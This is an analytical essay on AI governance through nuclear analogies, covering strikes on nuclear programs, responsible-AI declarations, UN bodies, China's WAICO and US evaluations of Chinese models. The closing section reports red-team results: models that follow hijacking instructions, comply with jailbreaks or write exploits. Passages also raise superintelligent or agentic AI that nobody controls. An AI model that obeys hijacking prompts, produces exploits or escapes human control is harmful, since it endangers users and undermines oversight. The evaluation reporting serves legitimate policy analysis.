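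Demand for superintelligence looks much more like Moscow's demand for germ weapons in 1971 than Washington's demand for gas in 1991. Powerful people in both the United States and China want advanced AI, and each side suspects the other of racing ahead. Neither would need to create a civilian front like Biopreparat, because ordinary companies already train the most capable models in data centers that also do permitted work. A large data center is harder to hide than a germ laboratory, which is why draft AI agreements rely so heavily on counting chips. But inspectors who found a data center would still have to establish what its owners were training there.

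## Military strikes on aspiring nuclear states

No government proposed bombing the Soviet germ-weapons laboratories, although Moscow had broken a treaty it helped to write. But Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, weaker states suspected of wanting nuclear weapons, while most countries that went on to build a bomb have faced sanctions or eventually won acceptance. A counterproliferation strike, an attack meant to stop another state from acquiring a forbidden weapon, might strengthen the taboo on acquiring the bomb by punishing violators. It might also weaken the taboo if other governments conclude that the attackers are protecting their own advantage.

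### From a breach to a loss of rights

The ordinary legal consequences of a breach are limited. If a state fails to account for its nuclear material, the IAEA's board can suspend technical help and report the state to the UN Security Council. The state keeps its other rights, including its protection against attack. Under the UN Charter, one state may use force against another only with the Council's authorization or in self-defense "if an armed attack occurs." Many lawyers would also allow force against a clearly imminent attack. A failure to answer inspectors' questions meets neither standard for self-defense.

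Calling a state an outlaw can put its rights at risk. Simpson, the historian of outlaw states, describes an "anti-pluralist" strand in international law that grants or withholds rights according to a state's character. The philosopher John Rawls argued in 1999 that liberal peoples need not tolerate outlaw states, which he defined as regimes that refuse to follow reasonable rules. President Reagan had used the term in 1985 for Iran, Libya, North Korea, Cuba and Nicaragua. Later American officials preferred "rogue state."

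Officials who argue for a strike treat a breach as proof of the government's character. They say that nobody can deter or trust such a government, so its having the weapon would be a threat in itself and an early attack would be self-defense. The George W. Bush administration put this argument at the center of its 2002 national security strategy. No court has to approve any step of the argument, and a government can attack even when no breach has been found, as Israel did in 1981 when it bombed an Iraqi reactor where inspectors had found nothing wrong.

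Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that Brent Scowcroft, the US national security adviser during the 1991 Gulf War, thought Saddam Hussein's "notoriously mercurial" behavior made an Iraqi bomb more dangerous. A government's record is relevant evidence, and Saddam had by then invaded two neighbors. But the label also depends on whether the United States needs the state's help. In 2004, the year A. Q. Khan confessed to his nuclear sales, the United States named his country, Pakistan, a major ally. An accused state can lose even small courtesies. *Iran At NPT RevCon 2026* (Sethi, 2026) reports that the United States objected to Iran's becoming one of 35 vice presidents of the 2026 NPT review, a ceremonial post.

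### Who was bombed and who was not

| Case | Treaty status | Evidence of a weapon | Response | Legal justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | NPT member, under inspection | No bomb; disputed purpose of the Osirak reactor | Israel bombed the reactor | Israel claimed self-defense; the Security Council condemned the raid |
| Iraq, 2003 | NPT member, under Council disarmament orders | Inspectors found no revived nuclear program, before or after the invasion | US-led invasion | Earlier Council resolutions, on a reading that France, Russia and China rejected |
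| Syria, 2007 | NPT member with an undeclared reactor | Strong for a secret reactor, none for a finished bomb | Israel bombed the reactor | None offered; Israel did not admit the raid until 2018 |
| Iran, June 2025 | NPT member in non-compliance, according to the IAEA's board | Uranium close to weapons grade; no known bomb | Israel and then the United States bombed nuclear sites | Self-defense |
| Iran, from February 28, 2026 | NPT member refusing access to bombed sites | Uranium unaccounted for; no known bomb | War with the United States, with new damage to nuclear sites | President Trump's stated motive was to prevent a bomb |
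| North Korea | Joined in 1985, announced withdrawal in 2003 | Six tests since 2006 | Sanctions; the United States considered a strike in 1994 | Council resolutions, for the sanctions |
| Israel | Never joined | An arsenal that it neither confirms nor denies | No sanctions over the arsenal | None needed |
| India | Never joined | Tests in 1974 and 1998 | Sanctions, then nuclear trade from 2008 | National laws and suppliers' rules |
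| Pakistan | Never joined | Tests in 1998 | Sanctions, which the United States mostly lifted in 2001 | National laws and suppliers' rules |

All the states in the table that were struck belonged to the NPT and had no bomb. The four that were not struck have nuclear weapons, and three of them never joined the treaty. A defender of the strikes can point out that the states that never joined had no promise to break. That is a fair answer about Syria, which built a reactor in secret, but it does not help defend the 1981 strike on Iraq.

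The Security Council emphasized that difference in *Resolution 487* (1981), noting that Iraq had belonged to the treaty since 1970 and that inspectors had found its safeguards satisfactorily applied, whereas Israel had never joined. The Council strongly condemned the raid and considered it a serious threat to the whole system of inspections. It also said that Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA. All fifteen members, including the United States, voted in favor. But the resolution contained no sanctions, Israel paid no compensation, and its main nuclear complex at Dimona is still closed to inspectors.

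When Israel bombed Syria's reactor at al-Kibar in 2007, few leaders complained, and according to Fuhrmann, some observers concluded that governments secretly welcomed the attack. In 2025 the United States joined the bombing of Iran and could have vetoed any resolution like the one in 1981. Horschig's dataset for *Turning a Blind Eye* covers preventive attacks from 1942 to 2023 and shows a rising trend overall. The stigma on bombing nuclear sites has apparently weakened, although the governments that do it still prefer to call it self-defense or say nothing.

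### When states attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) is the first large statistical study of attacks on nuclear facilities. It covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's facilities or seriously considered it. Because the data include attacks that states considered but never carried out, Fuhrmann and Kreps could study fear of a nuclear program separately from the decision to bomb.

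They found that states were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, when they had already fought the other country, when its government was highly authoritarian, and when the two had differing foreign policy interests. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. Fuhrmann's chapter adds that every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, although democracies including Australia, Britain, France and India also considered or built the bomb. Rivalry also matters. Algeria may have wanted nuclear weapons and had poor relations with Israel, but the two had never fought a major war, and Israel did not attack it.

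Condemnation appears more important in the individual cases than in the statistics. India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta several times in the 1980s, and Fuhrmann cites officials who feared that "the international community would condemn us." In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked Bush to destroy the Syrian reactor. Bush wrote in his memoir that he refused because an unannounced attack on a sovereign country "would create severe blowback." A memoir is weaker evidence than a record made at the time, but his refusal is close to the restraint a taboo should produce. It did not save the reactor, because Israel bombed it.

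Stronger states have also been targets of force. During the Second World War, the Allies attacked a heavy water plant in occupied Norway to stop Germany, then one of the strongest powers, from getting a bomb. Weaker states have also targeted Israel's reactor at Dimona. Egypt planned to strike it in 1967, and Iraq fired missiles at it in 1991, though none landed nearby.

In peacetime, however, strong states have carried out the strikes. President Kennedy considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, with options that included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs, and the Soviet Union considered a strike in 1969. Neither government attacked, and Fuhrmann says American officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. *Unfair fights*, a statistical study of rivals seeking nuclear weapons, finds that preventive conflict becomes more likely as the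 initial gap in power widens, and is most likely when a dominant power faces a rising state with weak conventional forces.

According to a cross-national analysis on the Rising Powers Initiative's blog, a state's risk of being attacked grows as it gets closer to the bomb, especially over territorial disputes. Once it has the bomb, the risk drops sharply, though not below that of countries that never tried to build one. A government near the threshold therefore has a reason to hurry and to hide its work.

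In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps argued from their findings that an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested. They noted that only two peacetime strikes had occurred since 1941, both by Israel, that Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly, and that Iran's scattered facilities would be hard to destroy. Their forecast failed, but the two countries exchanged direct fire in 2024, which supplied the history of violence that the theory requires. Their doubts about destroying a scattered program have held up better.

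### What the 1981 raid did to Iraq's program

For years, advocates of preventive strikes cited Osirak as a success. The raid destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France then refused to help Iraq's nuclear program. Fuhrmann and Kreps cite this as an example of a strike "stigmatizing" a program in the eyes of its suppliers.

Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and judged the attack less favorably. She found that it triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Her policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, explains that Iraq wanted to use Osirak to learn skills it would need if it ever got a more suitable reactor that inspectors did not watch, not to make plutonium for weapons there. Saddam increased the number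 of scientists and the funding at Iraq's main nuclear center tenfold, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the program.

Iraq still had no bomb ten years after Israel's raid, and nobody knows what Saddam would have done with a working reactor. He was also fighting Iran, which gave him a reason to want nuclear weapons even without an Israeli attack. The raid may therefore have delayed an Iraqi bomb even though it made him more determined to build one. Its clearest harm was that outsiders knew less about the program afterward, because the work moved from a reactor that inspectors visited to places they did not know about.

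Braut-Hegghammer hypothesizes that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the program is. A country with little nuclear infrastructure may decide that rebuilding costs too much, and one partway along might give up or persist. A country that has mastered the whole process of making nuclear fuel may speed up, and in 2011 she named Iran as an example. Syria, which never rebuilt its reactor, is consistent with this, but there have been too few strikes to test the hypothesis well.

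### Is an unenforced treaty better than a bombed one?

One argument for the strikes is that Russia or China can protect a friendly state from punishment by the Security Council. If nobody else acts, a government can join the NPT, collect its benefits and prepare a weapon at its own pace. *Playing to the audience*, a study of how states respond to violators, finds that the response to one violator appears to have affected whether other states later pursued the bomb. Its statistics suggest that this mattered more than the other factors scholars have proposed. Punishing a violator may therefore be worthwhile even when concessions would settle the immediate dispute more easily. Supporters can also point to Syria, where Islamic State later overran the area around the destroyed reactor.

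But the finding in *Playing to the audience* concerns punishment in general and does not show that bombs discourage other states better than sanctions do. Smetana and O'Mahoney (2022) question the common belief that violations only damage the NPT, using India's test in the 1970s and Iraq's program in the 1990s. India's test led to the suppliers' group, and the discoveries in Iraq led to stronger powers for IAEA inspectors. Governments can repair a treaty after a violation, and in these cases they did so by making cheating harder for everyone.

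The case against the strikes is that they make joining the NPT less worthwhile. A state that joins tells inspectors where its nuclear sites are and gives up the weapon that would deter an attack on them. If other states may then bomb it on suspicion, it would have been safer to stay out and build quickly. Chellaney (2025), in *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, accuses Israel, which has undeclared nuclear weapons, of using force to keep a nuclear monopoly and so encouraging the proliferation it fears. Libya's history also supports the argument. It gave up its nuclear program in 2003, and eight years later NATO bombing helped rebels overthrow its ruler. North Korean officials have cited this as a lesson.

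The strike on Syria was easier to defend than the one on Iraq in 1981, because Syria had concealed a reactor it should have declared. The strikes on Iran fall somewhere between the two. Iran had failed to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites, but inspectors were regularly visiting its main enrichment plants when the bombing began.

### What inspectors lost in Iran

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance over those traces. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel started bombing that day. Seventeen months later, the agency said it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

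The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published what it presents as the full text of the same IAEA report, dated November 13, 2026. According to this text, the agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its staff for their safety at the end of June 2025. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation on July 2. IAEA head Rafael Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend its inspection agreement. He and the Iranian foreign minister agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran declared that agreement over on November 20, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution against Iran.

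The IAEA estimates that before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the agency thinks more than 200 kg remains at one site, though it cannot check. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the previous quarter.

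Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes an Iranian spokesman who blamed the alleged non-compliance on the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks cannot explain the board's original finding, which came before the bombing and concerned older sites. They more plausibly explain the inspectors' loss of access, though the Western powers reply that no technical obstacle now keeps inspectors out. Iran has told Grossi more frankly that it will not cooperate until the wider political negotiations produce an agreement.

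Iran's envoy warned Western countries against making the IAEA a tool of war. Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* notes that Israel attacked in June 2025 a day after the IAEA board's finding, and that the 2026 war started a day after the agency reported renewed activity near the bombed sites. The reports probably did not cause the attacks, since attacks of this size take much longer than a day to plan, but any government deciding whether to admit inspectors will notice the timing.

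The strikes destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, which set back any Iranian effort to build a bomb. They also caused the rest of the world to lose track of uranium that inspectors had been measuring. Iran says it does not want nuclear weapons, and the missing uranium does not prove that it is building them. In September 2026 Trump was threatening to bomb another suspected site, Pickaxe Mountain, south of Natanz.

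### What Washington and Beijing agreed

On September 9, 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. An analyst at the International Crisis Group told AFP, in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), that the referral was "an exercise in futility," because Russia and China would probably block any action in the Council.

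Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington. The White House then announced that he and Trump had agreed that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* attributes to both governments the milder statement that Iran should honor its stated commitment not to develop such weapons. The White House wording places Iran under a permanent ban announced by two nuclear powers, while the milder wording holds Iran to its own promise, as one might hold any member of the NPT. China could accept the milder wording without conceding that anyone may enforce a ban.

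This partly answers Macdonald's question about whether China would help the United States police the treaty as the Soviet Union once did. China shares the aim but has refused to support the punishment. At the same summit, the two governments treated their own AI quite differently, agreeing to exchange views on risks and create a channel for reporting incidents. Trump also told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes."

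### A state accused of building forbidden AI

The nuclear record suggests that a state accused of building superintelligence would be in most danger of attack if it had an authoritarian government, had already fought its accuser and depended on a few large data centers. Signing the ban would not reliably protect it. Admitting inspectors might even make it easier to attack, since they would learn which buildings mattered. A cautious government would probably demand a promise against attack before it let them in. China, with its nuclear weapons and large armed forces, would have much less to fear from open bombing, although some strategists already propose that states sabotage rival AI projects.

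An attacker would have weaker evidence against an AI project than against a nuclear program, however. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and governments broadly agree on how much makes a bomb. No comparable measure shows that an AI system is about to become superintelligent, so an attacker would be acting on a guess. Bombing might also achieve less, because a developer could send a copy of a trained model abroad over the internet before the first missile arrived, which Iran could not do with its centrifuges. The targeted data center might also be running hospital records and bank payments, and it might belong to a company from the attacker's own country.

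The argument for acting early could still be stronger than it was for nuclear weapons. A new nuclear state can usually be deterred, whereas a superintelligent system that nobody controls might not respond to threats. A friendly democracy could also lose control of its system, so rivalry and regime type would be poor guides to which project to stop. A state would be very unlikely to bomb an ally's data center, so it would have to persuade the ally to shut the center down.

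## "Responsible AI" as a test of standing among states

Before a government treats a foreign AI project as dangerous, it has to decide whose projects it trusts. Since 2019 governments have adopted texts, most of them non-binding, on what "responsible" or "trustworthy" AI requires. Rich countries wrote most of these texts and then invited others to sign. A critic like Gusterson could see this as a revival of the nineteenth-century standard of civilization, with the signatories as full members and everyone else under suspicion. To support that view, the critic would have to show both that authorship was unequal and that the texts change how states treat one another.

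### The texts and their members

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in May 2019. They call for AI that is secure, respects human rights and democratic values, and produces results people can understand and challenge. Six non-members, including Argentina and Brazil, signed at once. A month later the G20, which includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, adopted principles drawn from the OECD's.

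In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 began the Hiroshima process, which produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Other governments can join a Friends Group that supports the process, but they had no part in negotiating the code.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 members, wrote a binding treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Eleven non-member countries, including the United States and Japan, helped negotiate it. The treaty does not cover national defense, and its parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

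Separate texts cover military AI. The United States issued a declaration in February 2023 and a revised version that November. States that endorse it say they will review the legality of military AI, test it, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Netherlands and South Korea meanwhile started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

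| Text | Main authors or hosts | Joined by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2019 | OECD governments | 42 countries at first | Yes | No, but it accepted the G20 version |
| Hiroshima process, 2023 | G7 | G7, with a wider Friends Group | Yes | No |
| American declaration on military AI, 2023 | United States | More than 50 states | Yes | No |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Netherlands, South Korea | More than 50 states | Yes | Yes |
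| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | South Korea, Netherlands | More than 60 states | Yes | No |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Council members and eleven others | Mostly European signatories | Signed | No |
| Paris AI summit statement, 2025 | France, India | About 60 countries | No | Yes |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Spain | 45 states | No | No |

Support for the military texts has shrunk. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, notes that 85 states attended the meeting in A Coruña, Spain, that February, but only 40 had endorsed its document by the end of the month. The list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has since grown to 45. Of these, 31 belong to the Council of Europe and four are African. Iceland and Panama, which have no armies, endorsed it as a statement about what kind of country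 they are. Pakistan also endorsed it and India did not, which suggests that a state's reputation in the West does not reliably predict whether it will endorse these texts.

The texts are weakest on keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a duty that only nuclear-armed states could perform. The first version of the American declaration included this duty, but the United States dropped it from the November version. The Seoul document included it, but China did not endorse that document. An expert commission then recommended a legally binding agreement on the subject, which the A Coruña document left out. In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, and according to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. The United States and China had told each other in November 2024 that humans should keep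 this control, so they accept the principle but have avoided making it an obligation to other states.

### The 118 states outside

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI counted how many states had joined seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN. The sample included the OECD and G20 principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention, and the declarations from the first two AI safety summits, at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. Seven states had joined all seven, and 118 had joined none.

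| UN regional group | States in none of the seven | All states in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 29 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 23 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 |
| Africa | 48 | 54 |

The highest counts are partly an artifact of which initiatives were sampled. One of the seven was a statement by G7 ministers, so no country outside the G7 could have joined them all. The sample also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which nearly every state had adopted, and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, one proposed by the United States and one by China. The lowest counts are harder to dismiss as an artifact, since nine in ten African states had joined none of the seven initiatives. A state could have been absent because it wasn't invited, saw nothing to gain, or had no officials to send.

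### What the UN bodies have changed

The advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue that would include every state. The General Assembly created both in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The panel's forty experts summarize research, and governments and others discuss policy at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI and cannot impose rules or inspect anyone.

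The United States objected even to this. When the Assembly appointed the forty experts in February 2026, the American representative demanded a recorded vote and called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence," according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Ukraine abstained because it objected to an expert whom Russia had nominated. According to the Inquirer, American allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as Russia and China.

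According to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), the panel's preliminary report, published on July 1, identified more than forty governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines around the world. They were inconsistent with one another, and hardly anyone had tested whether they worked. The panel also warned that many developing countries depend on AI they cannot build, inspect or adapt.

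The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on July 6 and 7. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports the UN's argument for it, that countries with advanced AI industries had written most of the existing rules while those most exposed to the consequences had the least say. The organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and data) first, while most other groups put safety first. This is a warning for campaigners against superintelligence who expect the UN's majority to be natural allies, because many of these governments worry more about having too little AI themselves than about others having too much.

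The Geneva meeting ended with a call for an inclusive governance system, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The next one is due in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. Estonia's ambassador, one of the two chairs, had hoped that Geneva would start AI's "San Francisco moment", a reference to the UN's founding in 1945. The veto agreed there had kept the great powers in the UN. Every government had an equal seat in Geneva, but the strongest one had already rejected the forum.

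A seat also does not change the concentration of hardware in the United States and China, which Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that the UN makes this worse by treating the spread of AI as inevitable and relying on private investment to bring it to poorer countries, which could leave them more dependent on the same large companies. Staying out of the market would not make a country independent, but McNeil is right that a voice in Geneva is a different kind of power from control of a data center.

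### How far the comparison with Gong holds

Each of the five requirements that Gong found in the standard of civilization has a rough counterpart in the texts on AI.

| Requirement for a "civilized" state | Nearest counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Basic rights, especially for foreigners | Human rights, privacy and fairness for the people AI affects |
| Efficient government and self-defense | Ability to test, oversee and switch off AI systems |
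| International law and equal justice | Legal reviews of weapons, and remedies for people AI has harmed |
| Permanent diplomatic relations | Attending summits and reporting to other members |
| The customs of "civilized" states | "Democratic values" |

The second row is the most revealing because capacity looks like virtue in the AI texts, much as an efficient bureaucracy was evidence of good character to a nineteenth-century European consul. A government shows that it is responsible by testing models, auditing them and publishing the results, which requires experts and computing power. Most of the 118 states have little of either, so they have no way to show that they are careful, even if they have never harmed anyone with AI.

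Insiders also control who can join some agreements. Once the Council of Europe convention is in force, an outside country that did not help to write it can join only if the Council invites it and every existing party consents. Gong's comparison with joining a club fits this rule well, but it fits the OECD's principles less well, since non-members have been able to adopt them from the beginning. The Global Partnership on AI, whose members commit themselves to those principles, even called for more low- and middle-income members in a declaration under India's chairmanship, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

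The biggest difference is how outsiders are treated. No country has had to sign an unequal treaty because it did not endorse a text on responsible AI. Supervision now falls mainly on members, since parties to the Council of Europe convention must report to one another on how they carry it out, and countries outside it don't have to report.

American chip controls come closer to the old penalties. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced the AI diffusion framework, which gave eighteen allies and partners almost free access to advanced chips and limited sales to most other countries. Good standing under the responsible-AI texts did not get a country into the top group, and Poland, Switzerland and Israel all faced limits even though they had accepted the OECD's principles. The framework ranked countries mostly by how close they were to Washington and how likely their chips were to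 end up in China. Alliances had also mattered more than declared values in determining which states were trusted with the bomb.

Medium-sized states have also been writing rules for great powers on responsible AI, the reverse of what happened under the standard of civilization. Japan, which had once fought its way to recognition as a civilized state, led the Hiroshima process, and South Korea, a former colony, helped to start the summits on military AI. RSIS describes those summits as an initiative of middle powers that could continue without the superpowers.

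Some outsiders would rather build AI than sign declarations about it. When New Delhi hosted a global AI summit in February 2026, C. Raja Mohan's Indian Express article *Bhabha, Cold War, nuclear technology, 1955* advised India to remember Homi Bhabha, the physicist who presided over the UN's first conference on peaceful atomic energy. According to Mohan, Bhabha understood that only countries with their own capacity can shape international rules. On this view, a country's standing depends much more on what it can make than on which texts it endorses.

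### A standard its sponsor no longer accepts

The civilizational reading also has to explain why the United States has stopped signing international statements on AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, while China and India signed it. At the United Nations that September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that only the United States pushed back and that Kratsios was also skeptical of voluntary compacts. A year after Paris, the United States also declined to endorse the A Coruña document.

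No one else has enforced the standard either. Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026), from an Indian think tank, concludes that every major power chose innovation over accountability that year. According to a Chatham House analysis, neither superpower will accept enforceable agreements for now, because the United States sees no reason to let others regulate companies it can regulate itself if it wants to, and China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training. "Responsible AI" may bind nobody if the strongest states ignore the texts and the weakest suffer nothing for staying out.

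A defender of the civilizational reading could answer that a hierarchical standard produces exactly this kind of exemption for strong states. The United States also stayed out of the 1899 declaration on gas shells and kept its place among the civilized powers. But the Europeans who applied the old standard claimed to meet it themselves, and that claim gave their judgments whatever authority they had. An American official who accuses another country of irresponsible AI today has to explain why the United States would not sign the documents that describe responsible AI.

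American refusal also affected other governments, though not always in the same way. Delegates in A Coruña said tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). In the vote on the UN panel that same month, American allies ignored Washington. They may have felt freer to do so because they gave up nothing by appointing scientists, while a military text touches on the alliance that protects them. Neither the allies' votes nor the summits have so far deprived the United States of anything it seems to value.

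The limited evidence suggests that signing the texts is a mild mark of respectability. Signing would become a real test of standing if governments or lenders made it a condition for chips, loans or market access. The European Union already applies its AI law to foreign companies that sell there, but a company qualifies for market access by complying, whatever its government has signed.

### China's alternative

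China offered a different standard in October 2023, when Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. It says that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress in AI, an obvious reference to American export controls. But it also says that major countries in particular should be prudent about military AI, which gives great powers a special responsibility despite the initiative's emphasis on equality.

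In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and on July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create it. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia among the founders. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) adds Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian members. Eight more countries joined soon afterward, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). African countries made up about a third of WAICO's founders, compared with four of the 45 endorsements for the A Coruña text.

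The day after the signing, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He also called for keeping AI under human control and objected to stretching the idea of national security to cover AI. The statement from the conference he was opening, published in Beijing Review as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting* (2026), called for urgent action on the "unfair distribution of power" in AI and emphasized capacity-building, which governments had ranked first before Geneva.

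This standard is less hierarchical in one important way, because a state can qualify without being a democracy or respecting any particular list of rights. Cuba and Belarus can join on the same terms as Brazil. That appeals to governments tired of being graded. The people they govern may see it differently, because a standard that doesn't cover a country's political system also doesn't cover whether its police use AI to track dissidents.

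Members are unequal because China provides the benefits. It hosts the headquarters, offers the training, and makes chips and models that members may come to rely on. McNeil's warning about dependence on Western companies would apply equally to Chinese ones. Like other great powers, China also deals with its rival privately. In September its foreign ministry called the new dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for global AI governance while still urging a central role for the UN, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said those talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Either country's own developers could create the first danger, whereas the concern about weapons is that other people will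 get the technology.

Some states have backed both standards, so the two have not divided the world into blocs. Brazil has adopted the OECD's principles and helped to found WAICO, and Pakistan endorsed the A Coruña text five months before it signed in Shanghai. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents a statement by G20 innovation ministers that September as the American answer to WAICO, but China's representatives also agreed to it. Smaller countries can get training from one side and investment from the other as long as neither side makes them choose.

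WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance in August, according to SESEC. Its rules will show more about its hierarchy than its founding language does, especially those on whether the other members can outvote China or question what a Chinese developer is building.

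## How open-weight and Chinese AI developers are judged

WAICO's other members may never question what a Chinese developer is building, but the US government has been testing Chinese models and publishing the results since 2025. American officials use the results to warn businesses against using those models, and American AI companies accuse some of the developers of theft. Most leading Chinese developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A critic who calls such a developer irresponsible could mean that its models are unsafe, that nobody can withdraw them once they are released, or only that the company is Chinese.

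### What American testers found

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, to publish its evaluations of Chinese frontier models. Whether a developer's faults become public therefore depends partly on its nationality.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

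Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." That was a broad conclusion to draw from three models made by one company. The choice of American models also mattered. MeriTalk reporter Hansen (2025) points out that CAISI left out Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI that has produced misinformation and hateful language.

The more serious dispute is over what CAISI tests. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Beijing company's model weights and ran them on its own servers. In the safeguard tests, the American models had the extra filters their developers add for the public. CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's own service might have given different results. DeepSeek raised the same issue in a 2025 paper in *Nature*, where it rated its R1 model moderately safe alone and much safer behind the company's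 filters. CAISI's approach makes sense for estimating what an attacker could do, since an attacker would download the weights and skip the filters. It is less informative about the risk to ordinary customers of a Chinese chatbot.

GLM-5.2 did better than DeepSeek's earlier models. CAISI failed every time it tried to hijack the model with publicly known attacks, and the model refused most of the plainly malicious hacking requests. But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop working software exploits without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. By reporting the improvement, CAISI showed that its testers were following the evidence, even if Lutnick had claimed more than the evidence supported.

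One of CAISI's measures is how often a model agrees with Communist Party talking points. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values," so a developer that obeys the rules will tend to do badly on this measure. A bad result is therefore evidence of state control rather than carelessness by the developer, though buyers should still know about the censorship.

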